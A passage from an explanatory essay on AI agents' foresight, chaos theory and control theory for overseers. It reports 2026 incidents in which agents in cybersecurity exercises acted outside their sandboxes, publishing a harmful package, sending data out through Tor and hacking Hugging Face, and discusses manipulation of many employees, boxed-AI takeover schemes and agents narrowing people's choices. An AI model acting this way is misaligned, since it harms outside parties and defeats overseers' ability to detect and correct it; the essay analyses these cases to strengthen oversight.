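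If the false belief explained the behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with extra signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

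Only an explicit statement stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the server was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never used that route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead. The false belief therefore affected what the model did, but until the evidence was unmistakable, the model either kept the belief or acted as if it didn't matter whether the belief was true.

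The incidents also involved an operational failure. Anthropic still thinks that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended, and it admits that it relied largely on a single layer of protection. But the reruns give little reason to think that the models would behave well once the setup was fixed, which is what calling the incidents operational failures suggests. Anthropic was also judging its own models, and it relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results. It has given METR access to investigate independently.

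### Letting agents preview their actions

Mythos 5 misjudged the consequences of its actions partly because it misunderstood its surroundings. A simpler test of foresight is to give an agent an accurate preview of each action's effects and see whether it makes better choices.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They distinguish foresight from planning with the example of a household robot that opens a window to let smoke out. The plan is sensible, but the robot doesn't foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill and spread it.

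Nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling through, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Before acting, a model could try out any move in an exact copy of the environment. These previews were always accurate, so if a model did worse with them, bad forecasts were not the cause.

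Six of the nine models did worse on average when the preview was available, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 40% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 35% to 27%. GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. Some gains on individual tasks were larger, with GPT-5 going from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

The models also differed in how often they used the preview. GPT-5 tried it at least once in 21% of its tasks, and Maverick in more than 99%. Models that previewed many moves tended to do worse, perhaps partly because they did so when they were already stuck. Requiring the models to preview every action lowered the average success rate on all four kinds of task.

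Qian and colleagues examined individual runs to find the reasons, using GPT-4o to help classify them. Some models kept revising their plans without making progress, and others misinterpreted the preview. In a separate set of questions about pictures, a video generator supplied the previews, and models mostly used them to confirm an answer they had already reached. If that answer was wrong, a plausible video could make the mistake harder to correct. Mythos 5 similarly treated evidence of the real internet as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was.

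The results are a weak guide to the best agents of late 2026. The strongest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. The models had not been specially trained to use previews, and Qian and colleagues think such training would help. Still, the study shows that an accurate forecast is not enough if the agent doesn't know when to ask for one or what to do with it.

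An agent can preview its actions in the puzzle game Sokoban by copying the environment, because the boxes don't move until someone pushes them. To preview its actions on the internet, an agent would also need to copy everyone else's software, which runs whether or not the agent acts.

### Feedback between automated systems

The harmful package reached the security company because a scanner reacted to it automatically, and the effect mostly ran in one direction. Feedback occurs when the reaction changes what the first system does next. Suppose the invoice agent sends a payment reminder and the customer's agent responds with a dispute, which prompts the invoice agent to send a firmer reminder. The two firms could end up in conflict before a person at either one has read a message.

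Whether such a loop grows or dies out depends on how much each round amplifies the last. Suppose one shop's pricing agent always charges 1% less than a rival, while the rival's agent always charges 5% more than the shop. Either rule might make sense alone. Together they multiply prices by

0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395

in every round, so prices double after 18 rounds. If the rival charged only 0.5% more, the factor would be just under 1 and prices would slowly fall. An overseer who knew one agent's rule perfectly could not tell which of these would happen without knowing the other's.

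The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which involved trading programs far simpler than today's AI agents. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described it in a joint report that September. That afternoon, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

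That rule is reasonable if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The reselling increased the volume, which made the program sell faster.

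A simplified calculation shows how this could run away. If buyers resell each contract m times within a minute, the program's sales add

0.09 × (1 + m)

times the previous minute's volume to the next minute's. With m = 2 the factor is 0.27, and the effect soon fades. Once m is above about 10, the factor exceeds 1, and the selling sustains itself until the order runs out. The real program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same firm, which had also taken price and time into account, had needed more than five hours.

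Share indexes that were already down about 4% for the day fell another 5 or 6% within minutes. The futures began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading, but many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly sold for a penny.

Experts disagree about what caused the crash, even with detailed records of the trades. The exchange where the futures traded disputed the emphasis on a single sell order. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but economists disagree about how much difference he made.

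Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were made at prices at least 60% away from the prices just before the crash. People who had sold at 50% below the earlier price took the loss, because their trades were not cancelled.

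## Chaos and the limits of any planner's foresight

More detailed records might help economists agree on what caused the flash crash, but they might not have let anyone predict it. In some systems, small errors grow so fast that even a huge improvement in measurement extends predictions only slightly further into the future. This limit applies to a superhuman planner as well as a person.

### How fast errors grow

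A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two copies that start almost identically soon behave very differently. A chaotic system has this property even though it follows fixed rules, and it never settles into a steady or repeating pattern. Someone who knew its starting state perfectly could in principle calculate everything that followed, but every measurement has some error.

Let δ be the error in a forecaster's knowledge of the starting state, and let λ, the Lyapunov exponent, be the rate at which small errors grow. After a time t the error is about

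δ × e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the expression equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani derive this formula in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* and point out that the horizon depends mainly on λ, because δ and Δ appear only inside a logarithm.

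Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If the starting error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate, T is ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 days. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds only ln(1,000,000)/ln 2, or about 20 days. By contrast, the error of a clock that gains a steady second a day grows linearly, so a clock that gains a millionth as much stays accurate for a million times as long.

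### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table, on which a ball bounces without friction between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its intended path, by a distance δ, it hits the disc where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least δ/R. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off course by at least

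(2L/R) × δ = 5δ

An error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on a disc into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better than atomic precision, so Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces. Better equipment does help up to that limit, since a player who could aim only to within a tenth of a millimetre could foresee about three bounces.

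Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some tasks leave little room to outperform people, although people often assume a superintelligence could greatly outperform them at almost everything. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no mind could predict a pinball's thirteenth bounce. Chess falls between these extremes and leaves plenty of room for improvement, so it is a poor guide to how far a better planner would outperform people at other tasks.

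### How firm the limit is for weather

The atmosphere may have an even stricter limit than the pinball table. The physicist Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and its owners halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are now in smaller swirls of air, where errors grow faster. If they grow twice as fast at each halving, each halving adds only half as many days as the last, and the total can never exceed

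7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 14 days

On this account, no improvement short of perfection would give a 15-day forecast. Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid flow have this property, and linked the question to the then-open problem of whether their solutions always stay smooth. AI agents at OpenAI have since proved that the solutions do not always stay smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but this does not settle whether ordinary weather has a fixed horizon.

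Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from the recorded weather on dates throughout 2020, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring its forecasts closer to what had happened. This cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and in the longest runs the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

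Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the right starting conditions. Some of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults. In Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the same starting conditions reduced the four-day error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The study is still evidence that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for longer than Lorenz's argument allows.

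The disagreement is about how much the smallest swirls matter. Palmer describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the starting error a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models the small-scale errors quickly grew back, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. Palmer considers this a defect, since an AI model cannot learn the effect from data too coarse to show it. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly. If Palmer is right, an agent that relied on such a model would overestimate how far ahead it could plan, and could not detect this from the model's output.

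### Schemes that run through people

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos to reject one type of story about superintelligence. In such a story, an AI sealed in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. It adds that few people's worries about AI rest on stories like this.

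The human brain may be one source of chaos. Errors in predicting chaotic activity in neurons typically grow large in under a second. When a brain is behaving chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon diverge from the original. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence may be unable to manipulate someone by testing messages on a simulation of them, and would then have to rely on general rules about people, as humans do.

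The evidence of chaos is less clear for whole brains than for neurons. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that researchers disagree about whether normal electrical recordings from the scalp show chaos or just noise. In one experiment it describes, neurons in a rabbit's smell centre fired chaotically until the rabbit met a smell it knew, and then the firing became regular. The right stimulus can apparently make a chaotic system predictable. Even if their neurons behave chaotically, people are also predictable in many ways that matter to a schemer. For example, most employees will open an email from their boss.

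### The AI chief executive

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, build a broader argument on the same limit. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI might one day pursue long-term goals, but they point out that its human rivals would have short-term AI to help them.

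Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both can have equally good engineers, so the second firm would need better strategy to outperform the first. They expect any such advantage to be small. As forecasts reach further ahead, the errors of even a sophisticated model grow until it does no better than a rule of thumb, and extra intelligence stops helping.

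Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who later became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future mayors 0.6, while future doctors scored 1.2. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

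They also argue that long-term strategy is hard to train. If each of 100 steps has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 finishes and earns a reward. Developers have since trained agents to do software tasks that would take a person many hours, so this obstacle is smaller than it seemed for work that a computer can score. It remains serious for strategies that take ten years to produce results, because a developer can't run thousands of ten-year trials.

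AI Impacts accepts part of the argument but thinks the conclusion is probably wrong. Chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them can still take a lot of skill. Another explanation for the Swedish scores is that firms also want charisma and accept somewhat lower test scores to get it. The scores compare people with one another, so they are weak evidence about a system that processes far more information than any of those people.

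A small advantage can also compound. Suppose the AI-run firm makes slightly better decisions than its rival and so grows one percentage point faster each quarter. If the two start out equal, the AI-run firm will be about 49% larger after ten years, or 40 quarters, without ever needing to predict more than three months ahead.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a more general objection. If chaos ruled out effective planning, it would do so for humans too, yet they build railways and win wars in a chaotic world. How many useful regularities people have yet to discover matters more, and chaos theory can't settle that. Continued progress in science suggests that there are plenty left.

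### Correcting course

A planner doesn't have to foresee the whole course of events if it can keep adjusting its actions. Around 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would control whatever they could not predict. The physicist Freeman Dyson called this a mistake in 1985, arguing that a small push to a chaotic system leads only to more chaos. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, recount how the argument turned in von Neumann's favour. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed changes can make a chaotic system repeat itself regularly, and experiments soon confirmed this.

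The method works because a chaotic system keeps passing close to regular patterns that it cannot maintain by itself. Suppose a fish population, measured as a share of its maximum, changes each year from x to

p × x × (1 − x)

where p depends on how much food there is. When p is 3.9, the population swings chaotically. A population of exactly 0.7436 would stay the same, but any small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. If the population happens to reach 0.7446, the deviation of 0.001 will grow to about 0.1 in seven years. A manager who raises p to 3.91 for one year brings the population almost exactly back to 0.7436. Sensitivity to small changes is what makes such a tiny correction enough.

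The manager must know the rule near the target, or learn it from data, and be able to change p in time. In the earlier example, where errors double daily and start at a thousandth of the tolerable level, a planner who measures and corrects every five days keeps the error to at most about 3% of that level. This planner could stay on course for years despite being able to predict only ten days ahead.

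A planner has much more trouble correcting errors when it cannot reach their source. AI Impacts estimates that someone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. Controlling a brain completely would take more than one input a second, some of them at microscopic points inside it. An agent that can only send emails cannot intervene nearly that often or that precisely. The AI in the box also cannot correct its scheme once the listener leaves the room. An agent that stays in contact can do much more, but it has to keep acting, which gives its overseer repeated chances to notice what it is doing.

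### Staying where things are predictable

Good pinball players rarely let the ball bounce unpredictably. As Heninger acknowledges, they catch it on a flipper, hold it still and aim for a ramp that returns it to them. They can play for a long time without predicting 12 bounces, because they seldom need to predict more than one or two. In an online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter expected a capable AI to likewise offer plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

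The invoice agent could use this approach with a customer who pays at irregular times. It could persuade the customer to accept automatic withdrawals on the first of the month. The firm's income would then be easier to predict, and the agent wouldn't need to forecast each payment or understand how the customer decides when to pay.

But the customer has also lost some control, because they must now cancel the arrangement before they can withhold payment over a disputed bill. An agent that makes its surroundings more predictable may do so by reducing other people's choices. An overseer who is reassured that chaos limits an agent's foresight should therefore also watch for attempts to remove that chaos. The approach has limits, since a relief agency cannot move a storm, and an agent cannot always reach its goal through the predictable parts of the world.

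### Preparing for several outcomes

Forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The more the results spread out, the less predictable the weather is. Palmer describes how relief agencies use these forecasts to prepare for storms before they know what will happen. They choose a threshold probability in advance and send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability of a storm exceeds it.

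Suppose sending supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm if a flood came. Sending them is worthwhile on average if the chance of a flood is above 1/5, so the agency might act when more than 10 of the 50 forecasts show one. It will often send supplies to places that stay dry, but over many storms it will still do better than an agency that always waits.

A planner can use the same method, and can also save its riskiest moves for times when the forecasts agree. The method works well when there are few important outcomes, such as flood or no flood. Preparing for every turn of a long plan is much harder. If other people can respond in three ways at each of ten steps, there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences, and some people will do something not among the three. The planner would do better to prepare for the next step or two and then reassess.

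### Relying on averages

Averages can be predictable even when single events are not. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that a climate projection estimates how weather statistics will change, for example as greenhouse gases build up, rather than forecasting the weather on a particular day decades from now. Insurers also rely on averages. If 10,000 houses each have an independent 1% chance of a fire this year, an insurer can expect about 100 fires, and the actual number will usually be within 20 of that, even though the insurer doesn't know which houses will burn.

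The unpredictability of individual brains protects people less from manipulation when an agent can target many of them. An agent that needs a particular person to reveal a password may fail because it cannot foresee how that person will react. But if any of 1,000 employees will do, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling for a message, at least one almost certainly will. The agent then needs only a decent estimate of the average success rate, which it can get by trying messages and counting replies.

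Averages from past data can fail when conditions change in ways the data does not cover. Beucler and colleagues report that AI weather models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which were absent from their training data. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. The insurer's estimate would also be unreliable if one wildfire could burn half the houses, because the fires would no longer be independent. An agent can make its own averages out of date by changing how people behave, for example if they learn to distrust its messages.

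### Long schemes and distant effects

Chaos therefore makes some dangerous plans much less plausible than others. An agent is unlikely to succeed with a scheme that it starts with one clever sentence and then leaves to run for years. It has a better chance with a scheme that it can monitor and adjust, and that uses predictable routes and doesn't depend on any one person. Vingean uncertainty, in which an overseer can foresee a better planner's success but not its moves, fits this second kind of scheme better, because even the planner cannot be confident that the first kind will work.

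The same limits apply to a capable, well-meaning agent. Suppose such an agent arranges food deliveries to a town after a flood. It can track the trucks, send others if a road closes and check that people have eaten, but it cannot foresee every later effect, such as whether the free food will push a local shop toward bankruptcy, or what the shopkeeper's family would do then. The agent might notice the shop's trouble and help, but only if it is still watching and able to act. Even if it makes no mistakes, it cannot guarantee that the delivery will do no harm ten years later.

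## What control theory says an overseer needs

An overseer may be able to control an agent without being able to predict it, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Control theory, the mathematics of such devices, describes what a controller has to measure, how quickly it has to react and how many different responses it needs. These requirements depend mostly on what the controller has to keep steady, and much less on whether it is more intelligent than the thing it controls.

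### The feedback loop

A feedback loop has a target, a measurement, a comparison between the two and a correction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write it as

u = K(r − y)

where r is the target, y the measurement and u the correction. The gain, K, sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. If a room should be at 20°C, the thermometer reads 17°C and K is 500 watts per degree, the heater runs at 1,500 watts. A heater on a timer has no loop, so it gives out the same heat on a mild day as in a blizzard.

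Correcting an error too strongly can make it larger. If each correction removes K times the current error, an error e becomes (1 − K)e. With K at 0.5, the error halves at every check. With K at 2.5, it becomes −1.5e, so each correction overshoots and leaves a larger error in the opposite direction.

The invoice agent already runs a loop of its own, in which it compares the books with the bank statement and corrects the entries that differ. The office manager's loop goes around that one:

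| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Office manager |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20°C | Correct books, no unauthorised payments, no misled customers |
| Measurement | Thermometer | The agent's log, alerts, the bank statement |
| Comparison | Switch | The manager, or a program that checks each action against a rule |
| Correction | Heater | Rejecting an action, removing a permission, stopping the run |

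Saying that a person is "in the loop" doesn't specify where. According to Zhu and Cai, someone may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a run or inspect the result, and each position comes with different information, delays and workload. A manager who approves the plan to correct mismatched entries cannot catch a wrong account number in a later tool call. Zhu and Cai would judge oversight by what it detects, how well and how fast people intervene, and whether the situation recovers, and the presence of an approval button is little evidence of any of these.

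The loop also has to be complete. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a legal requirement is under regulation only if someone makes it measurable, senses it through some channel, and connects it to a decision rule and an intervention. If nobody reads the agent's emails, nobody is measuring whether it misleads customers, so the manager's target of misleading none is not under regulation. A single audit can fail even if it measures the right things, because it happens once while the agent keeps producing new behaviour.

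Corrections can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", in which language models tend to repeat an earlier plan without taking in what a tool has just returned. An agent with this fault might also carry on after a written instruction to change course, but removing its permission to send email works whether or not it takes in the instruction.

### Observability and controllability

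A system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. It is controllable if the available inputs can move it from any state to any other. *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing companies' agents, credits the engineer Rudolf Kalman with formalising both ideas (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026).

Imagine an agent that has started paying some bills twice. Let x be the number of duplicate payments still outstanding, v the number it adds each hour, and u the change that the manager makes to that rate. Then

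x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

A manager who can see only the total can work out the rate. If the total goes from 10 to 15 in an hour, the rate was 5 an hour, so the system is observable from the total. A manager who can see only the rate knows that the agent makes 5 duplicates an hour, but cannot tell whether 10 or 1,000 are outstanding, however long they watch.

The system is controllable if the manager can choose any u. Starting with 10 duplicates and a rate of 5, the manager can choose u = −20, which changes the rate to −15, or 15 refunds an hour. The total rises to 15 in the first hour, before the change takes effect, and falls to zero in the second. The manager then chooses u = 15, which brings the rate to zero and keeps the total there. But if nobody will return the money, the rate cannot go below zero. The system is then no longer fully controllable, because the manager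 can stop the total at 15 but cannot bring it down.

Nobody has equations like these for a language model, whose state includes billions of numbers and a long record of text. Wang and colleagues cite an older principle from cybernetics, that a controller can often learn enough about a system by probing its inputs and outputs. The probes must distinguish the system's possible states, which the hospital's record of the medical AI did not do.

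A related theorem from 1970, by Roger Conant and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is famous for the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. The theorem is weaker than the slogan, because the model can leave out almost everything about the system. A thermostat, for example, models a room only by its temperature. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an overseer has to understand the agent in depth.

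### Requisite variety

Fourteen years earlier, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had described regulation as a game played on a table. An opponent, who represents the disturbances, picks a row. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Here is a small example with four disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
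|---|---|---|
| A | p | q |
| B | q | p |
| C | r | s |
| D | s | r |

The regulator can get outcome p for both A and B by changing its response. It cannot also get p for C or D, so at least two kinds of outcome remain.

Ashby assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice. Each response then produces a given outcome for only one disturbance, so c responses can bring at most c disturbances to the same outcome. With d disturbances, at least d/c kinds of outcome remain. An overseer who meets 1,000 kinds of disturbance with 10 responses is left with at least

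1,000 / 10 = 100

kinds of outcome. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety: a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must absorb. In Ashby's own example, a press photographer whose 20 subjects differ in brightness and distance needs a camera with at least 20 settings to make all the negatives equally sharp and dense.

Ashby stressed that no invention could overturn the law, because it is a fact about tables, not machines. For the same reason, it applies to an overseer only if the overseer's table meets the condition. If a column can contain the same outcome up to k times, the minimum falls to d/(kc). Suppose one of the ten responses is to stop the agent, and stopping makes all 1,000 disturbances end harmlessly with nothing done. The overseer then needs only that response to reduce the outcomes to one kind.

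People often state the law of requisite variety without its condition. Wang and colleagues, for example, state it as a requirement that the regulator have at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this version does not hold in general, using the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet those two actions are usually enough to get it somewhere favourable.

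Stopping an agent therefore helps only to the extent that it makes different problems end the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents, especially after consequential and irreversible actions. Suppose stopping makes 950 of the 1,000 disturbances harmless, but the other 50 involve payments that have already gone through. The original condition may still hold for those 50, and if it does, ten responses would leave at least five kinds of outcome among them.

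Outcomes can vary without causing a problem. Ashby defined successful regulation as keeping a few quantities, which he called essential variables, within acceptable limits. The invoice agent could leave the books in a hundred different states that are all correct. But one unacceptable state is enough to cause trouble, and we can't tell from Ashby's law how many of the remaining outcomes are bad.

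### How much information a controller needs

Ashby also concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the ten million needed for complete regulation.

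Later researchers worked out the exact minimum for simple systems. Let x be a deviation from the target that is multiplied by a at every step unless the controller applies a correction u:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

If |a| is below 1, deviations die out by themselves. If it is above 1, the data-rate theorem says that the controller must receive more than

log₂|a|

bits of information per step to keep x under control. Deviations that triple at each step require more than 1.58 bits, so a yes-or-no signal will not do.

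The reason is that uncertainty grows along with the deviation. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in a range of width W. One step later the range is |a|W wide. The correction can shift the range but cannot narrow it. A message of R bits can identify which of 2^R equal parts x is in, which narrows the range to |a|W/2^R. This is smaller than W only if 2^R is greater than |a|. *Control Capacity* (2017) describes x as a stack of binary digits that move up as x grows. The controller has to know the top digits to cancel them, and it must cancel them as fast as new ones rise.

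Random disturbances make little difference to the minimum. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that if a controller receives one of M possible messages at each step, M must be at least one more than the whole-number part of a. When a is between 1 and 2, two possible messages are enough. For example, suppose a is 1.5 and each disturbance changes x by at most 1. If x is known to be within 20 of the target and the message is only that x is too high, the controller lowers x by 15, which leaves it within 16 of the target. The next message reduces that limit to 13, and with further messages it approaches 4.

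This method fails if a rare disturbance can exceed any limit set in advance, because the controller will go on making small corrections while x keeps growing. Kostina and colleagues therefore had the controller regularly use a message to check whether x was still in the expected range. If it was not, the controller stopped correcting and searched larger and larger ranges until it found x. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests lacked such a check. Everyone assumed that the exercises had no internet connection, and Anthropic later said that validating all the access paths beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

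If a system has several variables, only those that grow on their own add to the minimum. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the total, for linear systems without noise, as the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors above 1. With factors of 2, 4 and 0.5, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step, and the shrinking variable adds nothing. According to the paper, different kinds of stability that engineers can treat alike in linear systems become separate problems in nonlinear ones. An office with an agent in it is not linear, so an overseer can't calculate a number of bits and rely on it.

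The theorem still implies that an overseer doesn't necessarily need as much information as the agent produces. An agent may write a million words while the quantity that matters drifts slowly, and one reliable yes-or-no alarm per step could be enough to control that quantity. But the information must be about that quantity. A manager who reads the agent's whole log may learn nothing about a payment that the log leaves out.

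The theorem also assumes that the controller can make corrections of any size. If no correction can exceed U, any deviation beyond U/(a − 1) will keep growing whatever the controller does. If a is 2 and U is 10, the controller can bring a deviation of 9 down to 8, then 6, then 2. But a deviation of 11 grows to 12, then 14, then 18, even if the controller measures it exactly and applies the largest possible correction each time.

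### What delay costs

Until a correction arrives, a growing deviation keeps growing. If it doubles every D hours, then after a delay of T hours it has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

A deviation that doubles every 6 hours grows 16-fold between daily reviews and about 1.12-fold between hourly ones. The daily reviewer needs more than 4 bits of information at each review and the hourly reviewer more than a sixth of a bit, so both need more than 4 bits a day. But the daily reviewer faces deviations about 14 times as large.

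Kostina and colleagues extend their result to systems with a fixed delay, so a late correction can still keep a deviation within limits, but those limits are wider and may be more than the overseer can accept. If harm becomes unacceptable at 100 times the starting deviation, the time available is 6 × log₂100, or about 40 hours. The prediction horizon for a chaotic system is calculated the same way. Those 40 hours have to cover the wait for the next check, the time to notice the problem and make a decision, and the time for the correction to work.

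In the incidents of summer 2026, detecting the agents' behaviour took much longer than stopping it. AISI says its agents' behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had built nothing to watch the test itself, but on the morning of 28 July its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs within an hour. Faster detection could have stopped the runs up to three days earlier, while a faster way to end them could have saved at most an hour.

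Anthropic's delay was longer. Its earliest incidents date from April, but it began looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, but the April runs had already ended.

OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents appear to have been active on the internet for several days before anyone stopped them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, and OpenAI confirmed about ten days after the intrusion that its models were responsible.

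The harm in these cases didn't double on a fixed schedule, so the formula gives only a rough idea of how much harm the delays added. It better fits the number of agents that used OpenAI's message board, which reached about 1,200 in roughly five days. If that number had grown from one agent at a steady percentage rate, it would have doubled about every 12 hours, and each daily review would have found about four times as many agents as the one before.

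### The conditions for being in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people often discuss losing control of AI without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a fair lottery, because no method wins it reliably.

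On this definition, control is mainly about getting what one wants, and directing other things is only a way to do that. A delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers steer, but it is in control of its deliveries if the parcels arrive on time. One can also have control at one level and lack it at another. The office manager may not know which commands the invoice agent will run and still be in control of the firm's accounts.

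Chin and colleagues give four conditions for being in control. The person or group must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. They also need a working control loop, made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop must have requisite variety. And if parts of the system pursue their own goals, as drivers and agents do, those goals must be well enough aligned with the overall ones.

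Any stage of the loop can fail while the others work. In 2018, the sensors on an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected Elaine Herzberg crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the vehicle struck and killed her, but its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk from cold weather, but NASA's managers launched the shuttle anyway.

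Chin and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A powerful heater that never runs at full output cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard. Likewise, if an overseer has the authority to stop an agent but never uses it, perhaps because stopping is expensive, then stopping the agent is not part of the overseer's effective variety.

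The conditions can conflict, because more freedom lets an agent handle more situations but also gives it more ways to work against its overseer's goals. If the manager forbids the invoice agent to contact customers, the agent will never send an unwise reminder, but it also can't ask about the disputed bill.

The definition is broad, which causes two problems. Chin and colleagues let the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context, so two people can agree on all the facts about an agent and still disagree about whether its overseer is in control. The definition also covers ordinary failures. They say that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose some control, for example by flooding courts with fake evidence faster than anyone can examine it. That seems right, but it is a different worry from an agent that nobody can stop, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence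 for the other.

### Does a better planner escape control?

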